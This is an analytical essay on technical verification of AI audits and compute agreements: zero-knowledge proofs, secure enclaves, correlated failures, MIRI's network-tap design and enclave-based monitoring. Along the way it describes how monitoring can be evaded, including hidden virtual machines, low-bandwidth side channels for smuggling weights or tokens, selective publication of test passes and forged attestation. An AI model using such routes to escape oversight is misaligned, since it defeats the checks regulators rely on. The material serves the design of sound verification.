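*Show Me You Comply* presents ZKMLOps, a framework for organising audits based on zero-knowledge proofs. It describes the output as proofs of "well-defined computational statements" that auditors can use as one input when deciding on compliance. In its main example, a bank proves that an approved model produced a credit-risk score from approved data. The auditor still has to check where the approved data came from, whether the proved statement matches the property the regulator requires, and whether the bank uses the same model in practice.

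The software's own wording is less careful. Its audit workflow returns "compliant" if the approved model produced the output correctly, even if that model discriminates against some applicants. A certificate that stated what the bank had proved would be harder to misread.

Bicakci defends narrow claims as a way to make part of an otherwise hidden process checkable. How useful this is depends on how easily a dangerous model could get the same certificate. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An unverified promise of safety should hardly change that estimate, because a dishonest developer would make the same promise. Now suppose that safe models pass a verified test 95% of the time and dangerous ones pass 10% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to about 90%. If dangerous models pass 80% of the time, a pass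 raises it only to about 54%, however strong the cryptography is.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can't choose which result to publish. If the developer can privately run 20 different tests, each of which a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing, such a model has an 88% chance of passing at least one, provided the results are independent. The developer can then publish a valid proof of that pass alone. To prevent this, the regulator should choose the test itself, or require the developer to register every test in advance and publish all the results.

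## Whether combined methods fail together

Regulators that doubt any single method are often advised to combine several. If an audit requires both a zero-knowledge proof and a secure enclave, a developer has to defeat both to get a false score accepted. How much protection the second method adds depends on whether the two fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not change the chance that the other fails.

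Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of accepting a false score. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a cause that the layers share, such as a flaw in mathematics that both use. In the 98% of cases without the shared cause, each layer fails with probability 0.03/0.98, or about 3.06%. The chance that both fail is then

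0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 0.021,

or about 2.1%, more than eight times the independent figure. If the regulator learns that one layer has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is 2.1/5, or 42%.

Adding a third layer with the same weakness reduces the 2.1% only to 2.0%. Halving each layer's independent failures also helps very little. Removing the shared cause reduces the figure to about 0.09%.

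These numbers apply only if the regulator requires both pieces of evidence. If it accepts either one, the developer needs only one layer to fail, and the chance that at least one does is 5 + 5 − 2.1 = 7.9%.

Shared causes of failure have the opposite effect on the regulator's six premises, because the argument needs all of them to be true. If we have 95% confidence in each premise and they fail independently, our confidence that all six are true should be about 74%. If a single cause lay behind every failure, the premises would be either all true or all false, and our confidence in all six should be 95%.

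### Causes that methods share

| Shared cause | A pairing that removes it | A pairing that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve mathematics | A hash-based proof and an enclave | A proof on BN254 and an enclave report with an elliptic-curve signature |
| Chip maker | A proof and an enclave, or enclaves from two makers | Intel's SGX and Intel's TDX |
| Compiler | Two runs of the test program, built with unrelated compilers | A zkVM proof and an enclave run, built with the same compiler |
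| Specification | A test, plus experts who examine the model directly | A proof and an enclave run of the same test |
| Site owner | A proof and an enclave, or enclaves at two sites with different owners | Intel and AMD enclaves in the developer's data centre |

Using two different curves may not remove the first cause. Intel's attestation reports use signatures on the curve P-256, and AMD's use the larger P-384. Valsorda suspects that only the smaller curves are at risk, partly because the NSA's notice still allows P-384 for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384, so the notice would probably have allowed it even without a new attack. A regulator therefore can't count on AMD's signatures surviving if Intel's fail. Post-quantum signatures are a safer second layer because, as Anthropic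 and OpenAI explain, they use different mathematics.

Chips from different makers can share a design choice that exposes them to the same attack. TEE.fail and DDRop worked against both Intel and AMD because both companies had dropped freshness checks so that they could protect more memory. RAND also lists enclaves from IBM and Arm, but a regulator would have to check how each encrypts memory before treating it as independent.

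Google's proof about its secret quantum circuit shows the difference between a shared compiler and a shared specification. One bug made the program jump to the wrong instruction, and where it landed depended on how the compiler had arranged the file. A second build with an unrelated compiler would probably have crashed or given a different count. The other bug was a missing check in the source code. Any correct compiler would have reproduced it, and an enclave running that program would have signed the false result.

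Any pair of methods could fail together if the developer is skilled enough to break both. For example, a company whose models are good at finding software flaws might find one in each layer.

### Proofs inside enclaves and chips from several makers

A regulator can run the proof software inside an enclave. The developer sends its encrypted weights, the regulator sends its encrypted questions, and the enclave returns a score, a proof and an attestation report. Unlike with an ordinary proof, the developer doesn't see the questions.

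The proof still supports the score if someone breaks the enclave, and the attestation report still supports it if someone breaks the proof system. Only the enclave protects the questions, however, so breaking it can leak them even if the proof is sound. Proving also takes much longer than running the model, which gives a malicious host more time to watch the enclave.

The other hybrid is to run the test on enclaves from two makers and accept the score only if both give the same one. This defends well against flaws like CacheWarp, which affected only AMD's chips. A host that used CacheWarp to lower the count of right answers on the AMD machine would have produced a score that didn't match the Intel machine's. The parties also have to prevent rounding differences from making the scores of honest runs differ. If both machines are in the developer's building, the developer can attack both physically.

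### A design without mutually trusted chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, has published a design for agreements between rival states. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that neither side will ever trust a complex chip that the other could have tampered with. The system works in six steps:

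1. Devices called network taps copy all traffic entering or leaving a group of AI servers and hash it in batches. Their circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram them.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so both states receive them. The inspected state recomputes them to make sure that the taps send nothing else.
3. The inspected state stores the traffic and lists what each batch contains, such as the reply to a particular request.
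4. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The inspected state has to supply the matching data to an isolated room in its own data centre.
5. At least three computers in the room check the data against the hashes, rerun the computation and look for broken rules. Each state trusts one of the computers, and a third party trusts another.
6. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. If they find nothing wrong, it can consist of just the hashes they checked.

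Both sides have to trust only simple parts. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. For heavy computation, each side's small trusted device can use an ordinary GPU. The device gives the GPU the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised GPU can't copy it.

The rerun has to match exactly, so the inspected state records the chip type, weights, software versions, batch sizes and how it divided the work among chips. Cankaya has used such records to reproduce the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model.

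The design aims to deter cheats, not to make cheating impossible. A state that wants to stay undetected should hold back if

*p* · *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If getting caught costs ten times as much as cheating gains, any chance of detection above 10% is enough.

The cross-check fails if all three computers have the same flaw, so Cankaya wants them to use separately sourced parts and share little code. Separate sourcing may be hard for the GPUs, because few companies make suitable ones and all three parties might buy the same model.

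### Where the taps can miss cheating

The taps can't hash traffic that bypasses them. Servers could send data by radio or through power lines, so the site needs filters, sensors and jammers. Cankaya thinks keeping these channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic than blocking them completely.

At one kilobit per second, smuggling out an 800 GB model would take about 200 years. But a token of text from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits, so the same channel could carry 59 tokens a second, or about 5 million a day, which might be enough for a small secret project. Inspectors can also fill the servers' spare memory with random data and demand pieces of it back within a deadline. This leaves no room for a hidden model, but it interrupts the servers' normal work for tens of minutes or longer.

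The basic design also does not tap traffic between chips in the same group, because there is too much of it. A group can be a few hundred chips when serving users, but training may need either a group as large as the whole cluster or much faster taps.

A mismatch can be hard to interpret because it could come from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The system deters nobody if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the inspecting state treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya leaves the details of the investigation to the two sides.

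The room could also leak the inspected state's information. The other side's computer could deliberately return a wrong answer, and the resulting disagreement would reveal one bit. Even a few bits can matter when the room contains model weights and users' data, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum fault rate.

Much of the technology exists. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange, for instance, monitors its network with 60 devices that copy and timestamp traffic. But the complete system is still a draft, and some parts, such as a fixed-circuit device that strips hidden signals from network traffic, don't exist yet.

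Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. Cankaya calculates that, at the speed of zkLLM, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day from a fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, an auditor could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests involved violations. Proofs would remove the risk of leaks from the room, but traffic could still bypass the taps. They would also replace three separate checks with one proof system, so a single flaw could again hide cheating.

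### Monitoring with enclaves

Gloria Z (2026) takes a more favourable view of enclaves in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a MIRI fellowship and not necessarily the institute's view. The paper argues that enclaves could let regulators enforce rules without reading people's conversations. The enclave's software would have to pass every request through safety filters and log how much computation it used. The auditor would examine the code and check the attestation reports, much as a user's app already does for WhatsApp's and Apple's private AI services. Because customers want privacy, companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the problems that an auditor would otherwise have to pay to solve.

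The main gap is that an attestation report covers only one virtual machine. The host can start a second one on the same hardware with a different model and no filters, and neither machine can detect the other. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the host hides 1% of this capacity. The hidden part performs 10^17 operations a second, so it would reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Inspectors could look for the hidden capacity by measuring power use and network traffic, or by rerunning random samples, but Gloria Z thinks there is no settled way to put a tight limit on hidden computation.

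She is also concerned about the manufacturers' root keys. Anyone who can use such a key to certify a fake chip can produce valid reports without owning a real one. In a treaty, a state could pressure a manufacturer based in its territory, so relying on makers from one country is probably unacceptable. She prefers open hardware as a remedy, with chip designs that anyone can inspect. Cankaya thinks that pursuing general-purpose chips that two rivals both trust is a poor use of effort. Researchers have shown that a factory can hide a flaw in a chip without changing its layout. An open design would not reveal such a flaw, which is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

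### What to rely on now

Enclaves are fast enough to cover every live reply, but the developer may own the machine and so have physical access to it. RAND's guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and DDRop contradict that claim.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on who owns the machine or who made its chips. But proving every live reply still takes too much computation, and a forged proof may leave no trace.

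Inspection and reruns don't depend on any single chip or proof system, and inspectors can re-examine stored records when better tools appear. But these methods need guards, sensors and access to the data centre. A state might accept these requirements under a treaty, while a company facing a routine audit would probably object to the cost and the risk of leaks.

For the regulator's one-off test, the best available combination seems to be a hash-based proof produced inside an enclave at an independent site. The two layers don't both rely on elliptic curves or on the same chip maker, and the developer can't reach the machine. They still share the test program, so a second team should write its own version from the same rules and compare the scores. For live replies, the regulator could combine enclaves with proofs for a random sample. Between rival states, the argument for Cankaya's approach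 is stronger, because each state can pressure its own chip makers and neither has to trust the other's.

### Replacing what broke and repeating audits

Otto reports that the NSA wants operators to build crypto-agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the whole system. Hurst adds that operators should be able to make such a replacement again without an outage. For an audit, this means storing the commitment, the test program and the questions in a form that a different proof system could use.

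| What failed | How to repeat the check | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier's software | Run the corrected verifier on the stored proof | Nothing |
| The circuit or test program | Produce a new proof with the corrected version | The committed weights |
| The elliptic curve | Produce a new proof with a hash-based system | The committed weights |
| The chip or its firmware | Run the test again on a sound chip | The committed weights |

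The first repair takes little effort. If the correction only adds a missing check, old proofs that were generated honestly will still pass, and the regulator can quickly recheck its whole archive. Replacing chips takes much longer. Gloria Z recommends treating old firmware as insecure as soon as a fix for a known flaw appears, even if nobody has reported an attack.

The regulator can reuse its old questions only on weights that the developer committed to before it could have seen those questions. A public, dated commitment shows when the developer committed to the weights. If the only evidence of the commitment is a report from the broken chip, the regulator needs new questions.

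It can also protect its existing records against later forgeries by publishing a dated list of their hashes with a post-quantum signature.

To decide which past audits to repeat, the regulator needs to know when someone could first have exploited the flaw. That date is secret for the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI say the flaws have always existed and that they found them "in recent months", but they are not publishing exact timelines. They told the US government about the flaws, and British officials have confirmed that they know of a discovery too, according to a report that Tsai quotes. Regulators in those countries may be able to get the dates, but others can't tell which audits came before the discovery.

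Repeat audits should start with models still in use, especially those whose audits relied on a single method. If one layer of a two-layer audit has failed, the regulator should find out why. In the example with a shared cause, the other layer has a 42% chance of having failed too. If the regulator can rule out the shared cause, that chance falls to about 3%, and the repeat audit is less urgent.

Under Cankaya's design, a state that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. A regulator could apply the same rule and withdraw the old score if the committed weights are gone.
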